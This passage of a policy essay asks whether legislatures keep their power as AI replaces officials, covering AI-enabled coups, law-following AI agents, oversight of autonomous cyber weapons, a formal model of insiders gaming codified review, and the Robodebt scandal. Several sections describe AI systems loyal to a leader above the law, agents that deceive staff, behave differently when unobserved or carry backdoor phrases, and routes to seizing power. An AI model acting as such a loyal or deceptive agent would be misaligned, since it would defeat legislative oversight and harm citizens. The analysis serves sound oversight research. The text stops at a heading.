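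The two claims imply different remedies. Better records and tests would make administration less opaque, but they would not give a government any new reason to care what citizens think, so it could publish everything and ignore the reaction. A government that used incomprehensible software but still needed its taxpayers might have to open its files if enough of them objected.

The dependence still exists. Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that workers have received around 60 per cent of US national income for over a century. Past automation did not end this pattern, and the claim that AI could do so is an extrapolation from what it might become able to do. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI may compete with them in nearly all cognitive work.

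### What oil states can and cannot show

The closest historical comparison is with "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their people. Kulveit and colleagues describe how such a government can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, while citizens who pay no tax have less reason to take part in politics. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI on society, makes the same comparison under the name "resource curse" in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Both works take the pattern from earlier research and do not test it.

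It matters whether oil money arrives before or after democracy. In the Gulf monarchies, it arrived before any elected parliament had secure power over the ruler, so it may have helped prevent democracy without destroying one. Norway was an established parliamentary democracy before it found oil in the North Sea in the 1960s, and its parliament can still bring down a government. Countries like Britain and Germany would also be established democracies when AI revenue arrived. But Norway kept taxing its citizens heavily, so it does not show what happens when a democracy no longer needs their taxes.

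The comparison with oil could understate the danger, because an oil state still needs people to work as police officers, clerks and soldiers, and advanced AI might replace many of them too. But oil in these states usually belongs to the government, while AI profits go first to companies. A government that relied on a few companies for revenue would have to keep them content. Parliament would be weaker in either case, but power might move to the companies' owners instead of the head of government.

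Voters could also lose their economic leverage and keep their electoral power, since a prime minister who no longer needs their taxes still needs their votes. The conclusion that parliament would lose its power therefore depends on a further claim, that the government could manipulate elections, ignore them or win them with superior means of persuasion. Both works make this claim, but the history of oil revenue alone doesn't establish it for old democracies.

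### Whether parliaments outlast the reasons for them

Institutions often survive the conditions that produced them. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960, and nine years later Parliament lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. This counts against a simple version of the dependence argument, in which governments granted political rights partly because they needed mass armies, so those rights might shrink when the need passed. It doesn't count against a broader version, because the British state still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, and no democracy has yet lost all three needs.

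An institution can also lose its power while surviving in form. Every British bill still needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. A parliament could end up in the same position, still debating and voting but with its agreement taken for granted. Kulveit and colleagues expect something like this in the milder of their scenarios, where people still vote and politicians appear to decide, but neither affects the actual decisions.

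Habit and self-interest both help a parliament to last. Legislators, judges and party officials have built their careers around its rules, and each expects the others to enforce them. A minister who defied a vote of no confidence could not be sure that the civil service would keep following instructions. But this deterrent works only as long as people hold the posts in which disobedience would matter. Any assessment of the strength of old institutions therefore has to consider the role of officials.

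### Soldiers and officials who disobey

In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. Soldiers entered the National Assembly, but enough members got inside to vote to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, which followed the report on coups, cites military commanders who refused orders and concludes that they probably prevented something worse. Nobody can know what would have happened had they obeyed, and the members' speed and the crowds outside may have mattered as much. But the Assembly's vote was effective partly because soldiers did not do everything they could have done to stop it.

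Refusal is an unreliable protection. As Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, states staffed entirely by people have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. Successful refusals also become famous, while nobody counts the unlawful orders that officials carried out quietly. The cases show that officials sometimes refuse and that this sometimes matters, but not how often.

The report on coups describes how AI could remove even this protection. It calls a system "loyal" if it puts one leader's instructions ahead of the law and the institution's own rules. In one scenario, a popular president orders departments to use AI systems that prioritize presidential directives and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but this changes nothing because the systems take over their work.

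Forethought does not think that AI systems would be loyal in this sense by default. It expects strong pressure to make them follow the law, especially in government and the army. It worries that leaders would push for obedience, that a crisis would cut short the checks, or that designers would tell a system to follow both the law and the leader without settling which comes first. A leader could also weaken a democracy without a coup, by removing checks one at a time. Forethought is particularly concerned about automation in bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

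AI could make even lawful orders more dangerous. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce minor rules strictly against opponents and leave supporters alone. An official who saw the list of targets might notice the pattern and tell someone, but an AI system that handled each case separately might have nothing unlawful to refuse.

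The report also describes a danger that could arise even if no officials were replaced. A few company executives or senior ministers could have exclusive access to AI systems much better than anyone else's at political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis. Legislators already know less than the departments they oversee, and they would then also be worse at working out what the known facts implied. Someone with this advantage might find legal ways around constitutional limits faster than parliament could close them.

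This argument assumes AI far more capable than the systems that existed when the report was published in April 2025, and better than the best human experts in fields relevant to seizing power. The report describes the arrival of such systems within five or ten years as plausible but notes wide disagreement. Governments have, however, begun to use general-purpose AI in sensitive work. According to Forethought, the US government reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in a raid in Venezuela and to help choose targets in Iran. This is evidence that governments will use AI for military work, but not that AI has replaced the people who could refuse.

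### When refusal is democratic

An official's refusal can also defeat democracy. Suppose a parliament lawfully cuts a benefit and officials who dislike the cut delay it for two years. These unelected officials have replaced the judgement of the voters' representatives with their own. Disobedience by soldiers can be worse. Soldiers' willingness to disobey helped the National Assembly in Seoul, but it has also helped to close other parliaments, since many coups begin when officers stop obeying an elected government.

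Forethought praises only officials who resist clearly unlawful or undemocratic orders. Parliament and the courts set the standard for what is unlawful, but officials must rely much more on their own judgment to decide what is undemocratic. An official may sincerely believe that a policy harms democracy when most voters want it.

Parliamentary accountability depends on where the decision goes after an official objects. An official who testifies to a committee passes it to elected members. One who refuses an illegal order upholds a law that parliament made, and one who resigns publicly gives members something to ask the minister about. Quiet delay is harder to defend because it keeps the matter from both parliament and the minister. The case for keeping people in government is therefore strong where they can testify and refuse illegal orders, but weak where they can only obstruct.

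The argument also overstates what parliaments get from officials today. The Osmotherly Rules already hold British officials to their ministers' position, so Parliament would lose less formal testimony than the argument suggests if AI replaced them. Parliament would lose more through unofficial channels, because fewer people would know what the department had done and be able to tell a member about it.

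### Building systems that refuse

The main reply is to build the refusal into the software. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in high-stakes government work should obey their users only within the law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever doing so helped their user and was unlikely to get the user into trouble.

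Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each statute into code, which works badly for rules that depend on words such as "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read and reason about ordinary legal language with some reliability. An agent could look up the relevant law, compare it with a planned action and ask a lawyer in hard cases. The law would treat the agent as a "legal actor", with duties but not necessarily rights.

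The law now restrains officials partly by threatening punishment, which would not deter a machine. In the paper's hypothetical, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden under American civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue. The agent is not a person under the statute, the state has immunity, and the agent deceived the medical staff. A legislature could still question the head of the prison service, but that would not compensate the prisoner.

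In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical assessment of the proposal, Hernandez Delgado traces its legal basis to the law on people who act for others. That law assumes that each agent has an independent duty to obey the law and remains accountable for breaking it. Without that duty, employers could profit from harm that their agents caused. The assumption fails for an AI agent that nobody can hold to account.

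Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records that participants disagreed about how well lawsuits could control private companies' agents, but few disputed that the threat of liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than its human officials. The Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe is director of research, hosted the workshop, so the panel was not neutral, although much of the discussion was critical. The proceedings also list the unpleasantness of congressional oversight among the pressures that an AI agent would not feel. Replacing people who expect to be questioned with AI agents would therefore weaken accountability even if the hearings continued. Whoever deploys the agents can still feel the pressure, but one minister would have to feel it for a whole department.

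Governments could instead avoid AI agents altogether in sensitive work. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt this would generally be wise, because agents could improve public services, rival states might adopt them anyway, and overseeing other AI systems may require AI. They ask which laws should bind an agent before it may do a particular job, which gives legislators more options than a ban.

### Who writes the rules and who checks them

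*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes enforcement through funding. Congress would fund AI agents for policing, prosecution, surveillance and prisons only if the agency first proved, by a method Congress had specified, that the agents followed the law. This suits a legislature that controls spending separately from the executive. In Britain or Germany, the majority that would set the condition also keeps the ministers in office, so ministers might largely write their own test.

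Someone must then decide which laws an AI agent has to obey. O'Keefe and colleagues start with core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and think it would be too burdensome to require obedience to every rule. Such a list could easily omit duties to parliament. Much of what British ministers owe to Parliament rests on resolutions, codes and convention, so an agent that followed only statutes might not refuse to draft a misleading answer to a written question. To preserve accountability to parliament, the rules would have to include the duties to answer truthfully and keep records.

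Unclear law is a harder problem. An agent that relied on its own reading might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them thousands of times. It could try to predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. Disputes over what a government must tell its legislature, for example, often never reach one. Even where courts rule, the designers would have to stop the agent from treating a bribed judge or a presidential pardon as evidence that an act is lawful.

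The US president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. If an AI agent accepts them all, a president can get round its refusals by first declaring the order lawful. If it rejects some of them, a system that a company trained overrules an elected president on what the law means. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that Congress may require law-following agents in the executive branch, but they leave the question open. Sending disputes to a court would avoid both results, although the ruling might come too late in an emergency.

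Courts could also gain too much power. If every government AI agent followed the latest ruling, a single district judge could change how all of them behaved the next day. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest having a randomly chosen panel of judges hear such cases first. Human officials adjust to new rulings more slowly, which is usually a fault but gives a higher court time to correct a bad ruling.

Another question is whether the agents actually follow the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could be sure that an agent behaves the same way when nobody is watching, or that it has no backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off its legal limits. According to Lawfare, the more basic problem of making AI agents reliably do what their users intend is unsolved. A test can catch an agent that often breaks the law, but passing a test would not prove that an agent always refuses to break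 it.

Laws written for people may also work poorly for machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some acts are harmless when done by one person but harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. Many offences depend on intent, which is hard to establish in a machine. An agent could compile files on a whole population without breaking any existing law, if legislators had never imagined that this would be feasible.

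The reply is also limited politically, because an agent that follows the law will follow a bad law, and a leader with a loyal majority can have parliament change the law first. Officials might resist the new law too, but the democratic case for this is much weaker than the case for resisting an illegal order. Law-following agents would therefore protect parliament better against a leader who ignored it than against one who controlled it. Making the leader go through parliament would still help, since a bill needs a public vote and gives opponents time to object.

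### What legislatures would have to demand

Refusal stops an unlawful act but does not by itself tell parliament that somebody ordered it. A leader could simply try another system, or reword the order until one complied. Forethought proposes rules that would bring more of this to legislators' attention:

- Agencies would have to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records.
- Software would flag suspicious behaviour to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or the court that supervises intelligence surveillance.
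- Whistleblowers in national security work would have clearer rights to speak to Congress.
- The Government Accountability Office, the audit office that serves Congress, would have more capacity to examine AI in national security.

The proposals also include technical training and AI tools for legislators. The report on coups adds that AI developers should share information about powerful systems with members of all major parties. That would help in a parliamentary system, where the opposition has the strongest motive to use that information.

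Forethought suggests that Congress put the new rules into the defence and intelligence bills it has to pass every year. A Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, but the department could withdraw it at any time, and no specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the armed forces. A dispute between Anthropic and the department has already drawn Congress's attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance. Companies cannot easily enforce limits on their own, partly because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data.

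Automation could even provide better evidence than officials do. AI agents produce records as they work, often including written reasoning, and other systems can search those records for signs of abuse. Committees have no comparable way to examine the thinking of civil servants. But the written reasoning may not reflect what determined the agent's action, and the executive would hold the logs. If a committee received only the cases flagged by the executive's software, it would depend on whoever set the threshold for flagging. Giving the audit office independent access to the logs would reduce that dependence, provided the government could not withhold them by classifying them.

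Forethought concedes that some of these rules might slow the government's adoption of AI, and the report on coups accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards. The report replies that a leader would find some of them hard to remove, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. But a government can change suppliers or pass a law. The better reply is that safeguards make it harder to seize power on impulse, and that removing them would alert legislators while they could still act.

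### Evidence that would count against the argument

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly. Their indicators include AI's share of the economy, the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in policymaking and the security forces, and how much democratic procedures still change outcomes. The last would be the most useful for parliaments and probably the hardest to measure. Counting hearings or questions would not measure it, because under this argument the procedures will continue even if they no longer change outcomes.

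A better test is to follow conflicts between the legislature and the executive. Researchers could record how often ministers hand over documents they wanted to keep, drop a programme after losing a vote, or dismiss someone they wanted to protect, and compare departments that have automated heavily with those that have not. If legislatures kept winning these conflicts where AI had replaced most officials, that would count strongly against the claim that their power depends on people who can refuse. Testing the claim about citizens would take longer and would require a democracy that drew most of its revenue from AI and whose voters could still vote the government out.

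The argument would gain support if officials refused an order or resigned, the government carried on with AI systems in their place, and parliament then found that it could not make the government stop. A single ignored vote would be weak evidence, because governments already defy parliaments when party loyalty protects them.

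## Oversight of secret and inherited systems: evidence from statutes and formal models

Researchers can follow a conflict between a legislature and its government when the two sides argue in public, but they rarely can when it concerns military or intelligence systems, because the operations are secret. They also have few past cases to study of a new government inheriting AI systems and using them for other purposes. Research on both subjects therefore relies on statutes and formal models rather than records of what anyone actually did. Statutes set out what a government may or must tell a committee, and models show what people with given motives would have reason to do.

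### Access to secrets without access to operations

Many democracies have a committee that hears classified evidence in private. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026, preprint) examines whether six such committees could review an autonomous cyber weapon, software that attacks computer systems without a person approving each attack. It scores each committee on five points: a legal right to classified material, power to compel evidence, closed sessions, power to publish findings, and a mandate that covers AI or cyber operations.

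Five of the six committees have some right to classified material and can meet in closed session. Malik and colleagues first took this as good news, but changed their minds because the laws that give committees access to secrets often exclude information about particular operations that are about to start or already running. A useful notification would concern such an operation. They explain the exclusion as a bargain in which governments agreed to share secrets on the understanding that legislators would not second-guess operations in progress.

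| Body | Obstacle to hearing about a current operation, according to Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom: Intelligence and Security Committee | The law excludes ongoing operations, and the Prime Minister has a veto |
| United States: House and Senate intelligence committees | None for covert action, but military operations follow other rules |
| Australia: Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
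| France: Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | The law excludes ongoing operations and the instructions authorising them |
| Germany: Parliamentary Control Panel | It covers three intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units, and the government can refuse some information |
| India: Standing Committee on Defence | It has no legal right to classified briefings |

Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one of the six, the American committees, could lawfully receive such a notification today. They treat Canada, which they did not score, as a model for reform. A Canadian minister can block the review of an ongoing activity if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons, and the block ends when the activity does.

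### One notification from authorisation to published summary

The proposed remedy is a duty to notify the committee within 72 hours about any offensive cyber operation that could affect civilian infrastructure and in which the software acts without a person approving each attack. In a hypothetical case, a country has adopted the proposal, and its cyber command wants to send an AI agent into the computer network of a hostile state's railway.

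1. At nine on Monday morning, a commander authorises the operation. The record names the unit, the limits on the agent and the person in command. The clock starts.
2. Legal and technical staff confirm who is deploying the agent and who is responsible for it, and check that the expected harm to civilians is proportionate.
3. By nine on Thursday, the responsible minister notifies the committee. The notice confirms that these checks took place and describes the target and the foreseeable side effects.
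4. The minister may postpone the committee's full review while the agent is at work, but must give reasons and must let the review go ahead once the operation ends.
5. The committee questions the staff who made the checks, in closed session. It can ask what they read, which risks they weighed and who approved the result.
6. The committee writes a finding, officials remove classified details, and the public gets a summary.

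If the government sends no notice, a separate legal duty to report that failure applies. The interviews are meant to deter false notices, which are easy to write but hard for several people to defend consistently under repeated questioning. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the notice is a fire alarm and the interviews are a police patrol. Malik and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this idea in classified oversight.

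The draft has some gaps. It first describes the notice as a set of confirmations without the underlying evidence, but later says that the committee should receive the authorisation record itself. A committee that receives only confirmations has to take the government's word until it can interview someone. The draft also sets no maximum length for the postponement, and an agent might stay inside a foreign network for years. Software that only recommends targets to a human officer would fall outside the duty, although legislators may have just as many questions about it.

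The last step could also take far longer than the first five. Malik and colleagues base the published summary on British practice, which the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) describes. The agencies check the facts and request deletions, and they must show what damage publication would do. If the committee rejects a request and the agency still expects serious damage, the head of the agency must argue the case in person. The report then goes to the Prime Minister. A report on international partnerships took more than two years to reach publication, partly because the government delayed it for a long time.

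### What British law allows

The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament lists the National Cyber Force, Britain's unit for offensive cyber operations, among the bodies it oversees. Malik and colleagues are right about that, but they describe only part of the rule on current operations. The *Justice and Security Act 2013* gives the committee three alternative routes to a particular operation:

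- The committee and the Prime Minister agree that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation and is of significant national interest.
- The Prime Minister asks the committee to consider it.
- The committee considers only information that an agency or department provides voluntarily.

Only the first route excludes ongoing operations. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament made the same point in July 2025, after Ben Wallace, a former defence secretary, discussed its remit on the radio. Its *Statements* entry concedes that the committee may have no right to demand information about current operations, but adds that it can examine them with ministers' agreement and has often done so. This is rare evidence of what the committee does in practice, although it comes from the committee itself and includes no examples.

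A British government could therefore send the committee a 72-hour notice without any change in the law, but it doesn't have to. According to the official notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the committee's power to require information does not extend to the voluntary route, so the follow-up questions meant to expose a false notice would also depend on the government's goodwill. Malik and colleagues have found a real weakness, but because it lies in the government's discretion, a government that wanted scrutiny could remedy much of it at once.

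The committee's powers are limited even over past operations. A Secretary of State can withhold sensitive information from it on national security grounds, as well as any information a minister could properly refuse to an ordinary select committee. Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026), a page of parliamentary records, includes a question about whether the government would let the committee summon witnesses and punish members of the intelligence services who mislead it. Dan Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister, replied in April 2026 that the current arrangements were fit for purpose.

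A table of statutory powers would also not show whether a committee was able to use them. The ISC ceased to exist when Parliament dissolved on 30 May 2024, and Parliament did not reconstitute it until 16 December, so a notice sent in those months would have had no recipient. According to the committee's annual report, resource shortages, governance problems and an outdated agreement about its remit had also "at times left the Committee unable to perform its statutory functions".

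### What American law requires

A covert action is an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the President must first sign a written "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The House and Senate intelligence committees must normally receive the finding before the action starts. The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that these rules also apply to cyber capabilities used in a covert action.

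In extraordinary circumstances, the President may share the finding with only the "Gang of Eight": the four party leaders in Congress and the senior member of each party on the two committees. The President must explain the restriction in writing and give the other committee members a general description of the finding. After 180 days, the President must either give all committee members access to the finding or submit a new explanation for the restriction, which the President can do repeatedly.

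The statute sets no deadline for informing the full committees, although Malik and colleagues write that the committees must be informed within a bounded period. A President who gives no prior notice need only inform them "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

Under another section of the U.S. Code, an intelligence activity can start without the committees' approval, so notice does not give them a veto. Congress can still refuse to fund the activity, and agencies may not spend money on a covert action until the President has made a finding. The Congressional Research Service reports that observers described some past notifications as oral, often cursory, and limited to a few committee leaders and senior staff.

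The President must also report any significant change to an approved covert action. If an AI agent moved from a military network into a civilian one, that might well be a significant change, but officials could report it only if they noticed it.

"Traditional" military activities are not covert actions and follow separate rules. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* (2016) sets a 48-hour deadline for notice of certain operations, mainly those to kill or capture particular people. Malik and colleagues contrast this with military cyber operations, for which they find only a quarterly briefing to the defence committees, which would not reveal the authorisation of any single attack.

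This overlooks two duties elsewhere in the same part of the U.S. Code that already give Congress notice of some individual operations. Since 2017 the Secretary of Defense has had to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation. The definition covers offensive operations against countries with which the United States is not in open hostilities, if the operation carries a medium or high risk of, for example, collateral effects or political retaliation. The Secretary must also report the use of an approved cyber weapon within 48 hours.

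The proposal would still change when the reporting clock starts. It now starts after the operation or the use of the weapon, but would instead start at authorisation, which matters for an agent that may run for months. Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argued that the duty to report sensitive operations would not change oversight of some preparatory ones, such as getting into a network ahead of a physical attack. Congress rewrote the definition of a sensitive operation in 2021, so that argument may need revising. The intelligence and defence committees also receive different notices, and neither group necessarily has all the information.

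### Weaknesses in the scores and cases

Malik and colleagues scored the six bodies themselves. As a check, they ran one large language model three separate times to score the same bodies and answer whether each could lawfully receive material about a current operation. The runs agreed with one another on 30 of 36 answers. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.82 overall but only 0.24 for the power to compel evidence. The runs matched the researchers' scores exactly in 53 per cent of cases.

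All three runs also produced the answer that the British committee could not lawfully receive material about a current operation, which is wrong under the Act. Copies of one model can easily share a mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Malik and colleagues accept that the check does not replace a second human coder.

The three case studies are weaker still. Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, sabotaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme. NotPetya, which American prosecutors attributed to Russian military intelligence, caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries in 2017. Both were malicious programs that followed instructions written by people. Malik and colleagues call the third case, a Chinese campaign known as Volt Typhoon, AI-driven, but human hackers also use the technique they describe, which is to avoid detection by using tools already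 on the victim's system.

They find that no legislature reviewed any of the three operations beforehand. China has no body that could have done so, as they acknowledge, and Russia's parliament is a poor test of democratic oversight. The remaining case is Stuxnet, which they attribute to the United States and Israel. Their claim that no congressional committee knew of it in advance relies on a journalist's account of a secret programme, and a briefing to a few legislators might never have become public.

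### When a successor inherits the system

Even a committee with full access would be examining an AI system while the government that built it was still in power. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models what could happen when that government loses power and its successor inherits both the AI and the rules for checking it.

The model has two players. The first, called "institutions", is a legislature, agency or coalition that adopts AI in good faith. The second is the next executive, which is autocratic with probability δ and democratic otherwise. Events happen in three stages:

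1. Laws and long-term investment fix the safeguards, such as access controls and ways to reverse a bad decision.
2. Under pressure to cut costs and delays, the institutions choose the scale of AI-assisted review, x, and its codification, s. Scale is the share of official decisions that go through the system. Codification, from 0 to 1, is how standardised and repeatable the checks are. A larger system needs more of it, because there are too few staff to settle every doubtful case by hand.
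3. The new executive takes over. An autocratic one tries to weaken the limits on its power.

Peterson assumes that the law clearly permits some actions, clearly forbids others and leaves the rest in doubt. The review system passes or flags each proposed action, and Peterson calls the boundary between passed and flagged actions the "alignment surface". The term does not refer to aligning an AI system's goals with human ones.

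An autocrat can break the law openly, which succeeds with probability F₀. Codification lowers F₀ because good records make violations easier to detect and reverse. The alternative is to find actions in the doubtful area that pass review but gradually weaken courts, elections or parliament. The model gives this second route an intensity of μ₀ + ηxs. The term μ₀ is the risk that would exist without a standardised system, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit such a system. Safeguards can lower both. If an autocrat takes office, the probability that at least one route succeeds is:

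F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × e^−(μ₀ + ηxs)

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. Half of all decisions go through the system (x = 0.5), μ₀ is 0.05, and η is 1 except in the last row.

| Codification (s) | Open abuse succeeds (F₀) | Abuse that passes review succeeds | Either succeeds (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 14% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 26% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 39% | 45% |
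| 0.9, with η halved by safeguards | 10% | 24% | 32% |

In the second row, for instance, the intensity is 0.05 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. Since e^−0.30 is about 0.74, F is 1 − 0.85 × 0.74, or 37 per cent. These risks apply only if an autocrat takes office. If the chance of that were one in ten, the overall risk in this row would be 3.7 per cent.

In this example, moderate codification makes the country safer because it prevents much open abuse. Further codification prevents little more and makes the second route easier, so the total risk rises again. In general, this reversal, which is Peterson's central result, begins when (1 − F₀)ηx exceeds the rate at which F₀ is still falling.

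The model also implies a limit on the share of decisions the system could handle. That limit is about a third if parliament would accept at most a 30 per cent chance that the second route succeeds, with codification at 0.9 and η at 1.

### How clear rules can help someone evade them

Suppose a broadcasting regulator uses AI to check every licence refusal for a legal ground, supporting evidence and consistency with earlier cases. A new government wants to close stations that criticise it. Its officials draft a refusal, and the system flags it for lack of evidence. They cite a minor technical breach, and the draft passes. They can now use the same wording against thirty other stations, and a committee that asks for the files will find each one in order.

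In an older ministry, this would have taken many officials, any of whom could have refused. The new government depends on fewer people, and it needs only a checker that applies its criteria honestly and predictably, not the loyal AI systems that Forethought described.

Peterson does not conclude that governments should keep worse records. The model separates auditability, which helps overseers find violations, from standardisation, which helps insiders learn what will pass. The first lowers the risk and the second raises it, but reforms often increase both together. Three kinds of safeguard could keep them apart:

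- Limits on how many versions of a decision officials can submit.
- Separation between the people who review decisions and those who carry them out, so that detailed feedback is harder to exploit.
- Appeals and other remedies fast enough to reverse a harmful decision before it has done its work.

Restricting feedback has a drawback, since honest officials also use it to learn how to apply the law. Parliaments could add a safeguard with fewer drawbacks by asking for the rejected drafts along with the final decision. A committee would learn little from a single polished refusal, but it would have many questions to ask if a dozen earlier drafts each gave a different reason for closing the same station.

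In the model, the danger could also outlast the financial pressure that caused it. A government short of money may expand AI-assisted review faster than parliament can fund independent reviewers. After the crisis, later governments may find a full rebuild too expensive and repair the system only partially.

These results depend on the model's assumptions. Peterson shows that the reversal can disappear if codification settles doubtful points of law quickly enough, because insiders then have less ambiguity to exploit. The quantities in the formula are not based on data. The model also holds the safeguards fixed after the change of government. This may exaggerate the danger, because parliament cannot tighten them when it notices an evasion, or understate it, because the autocrat cannot abolish them. Tax advisers have exploited detailed rules for generations without AI, and Peterson accepts that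 any standard procedure can be learned, but argues that AI matters because one way of checking decisions could spread across far more of government.

Part of Peterson's argument could be tested. Peterson predicts that after a change of government, actions that pass every formal check but arouse public opposition will be more common where AI-assisted review is widespread and its criteria are stable. The effect should be strongest where officials get quick feedback on their drafts, and weaker where AI only gives advice. To test these predictions, researchers would need to compare agencies before and after a change of government and, ideally, see the rejected drafts.

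## Case reports of automated decisions that parliaments caught late

Official inquiries sometimes obtain the kind of drafts needed to test Peterson's predictions. In Australia, investigators compared successive versions of a budget proposal and found that the word "averaging" had disappeared. Such evidence can show whether a government was unable to explain its software or preferred not to.

### How Robodebt created false debts

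In 2015 the Australian Department of Human Services began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. People on these benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's payment depended on what they had earned in it. The tax office held figures for their pay over the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme compared the two:

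1. The department took a person's pay for the year from tax records.
2. It spread that pay evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that the report had been correct.
5. If the person failed to do so, it demanded part of the benefit back.

This example uses invented numbers and a simplified income test. The full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Anna earns A$1,000 every fortnight and claims a reduced benefit all year. Ben earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses his job, and claims the full benefit for the other half. Both report their earnings honestly.

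| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Average per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Real earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit correctly paid per fortnight | A$100 | A$550 |
| Benefit due if the average were true | A$100 | A$100 |
| Alleged overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Fortnights on benefit | 26 | 13 |
| Alleged debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

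Averaging gives the right answer for Anna because her pay never varied. Ben owes nothing, but he will receive a bill for A$5,850 unless he can prove when he earned his money. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so he might need payslips that are several years old.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an independent inquiry with power to compel evidence, later investigated how this happened. According to the *Summary of the report* by the Attorney-General's Department, officials had seldom used averaging before, and usually with the claimant's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable. In 2014 the department compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed. The department therefore knew before the launch that averaging almost always produced the wrong amount, although a wrong amount doesn't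 mean that the person owed nothing.

InQueensland's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims, a figure that probably includes people who received a demand but never paid. The government expected the scheme to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million. In 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims.

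### What officials told the cabinet and the Ombudsman

Human Services paid the benefits, but a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for the law governing them. In 2014 one of its lawyers advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with that law. The Royal Commission found that Human Services dealt with the objection by removing the references to averaging from its brief to the minister. The proposal that reached a cabinet committee in March 2015 included an assurance that how income was assessed would not change.

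The Royal Commission did not treat all the ministers alike:

- Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, had received a brief which told him that the plan needed new legislation. The final proposal contradicted this, and he did not ask why. The Royal Commission concluded that he had allowed cabinet to be misled, and rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice.
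- Marise Payne, the human services minister at the time, was entitled to rely on the assurance in the proposal. Her wider responsibility for a department whose officials had misled cabinet was among the "matters for Parliament and the electorate, not this Commission".
- Christian Porter, the social services minister during the public outcry of early 2017, should at least have asked to see his department's legal advice.
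- Alan Tudge, who became human services minister in 2016, abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

Several officials objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with her managers in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, a year later. An acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop working on that request because she feared the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful.

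The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about departments, had opened an inquiry that month. Officials from both departments met the Ombudsman's staff without mentioning the legal advice of 2014. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) describes evidence that officials had contributed to the report's text, including its recommendations. One official said this was normal practice and that the Ombudsman had been free to reject their suggestions.

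### What the Senate could and could not find out

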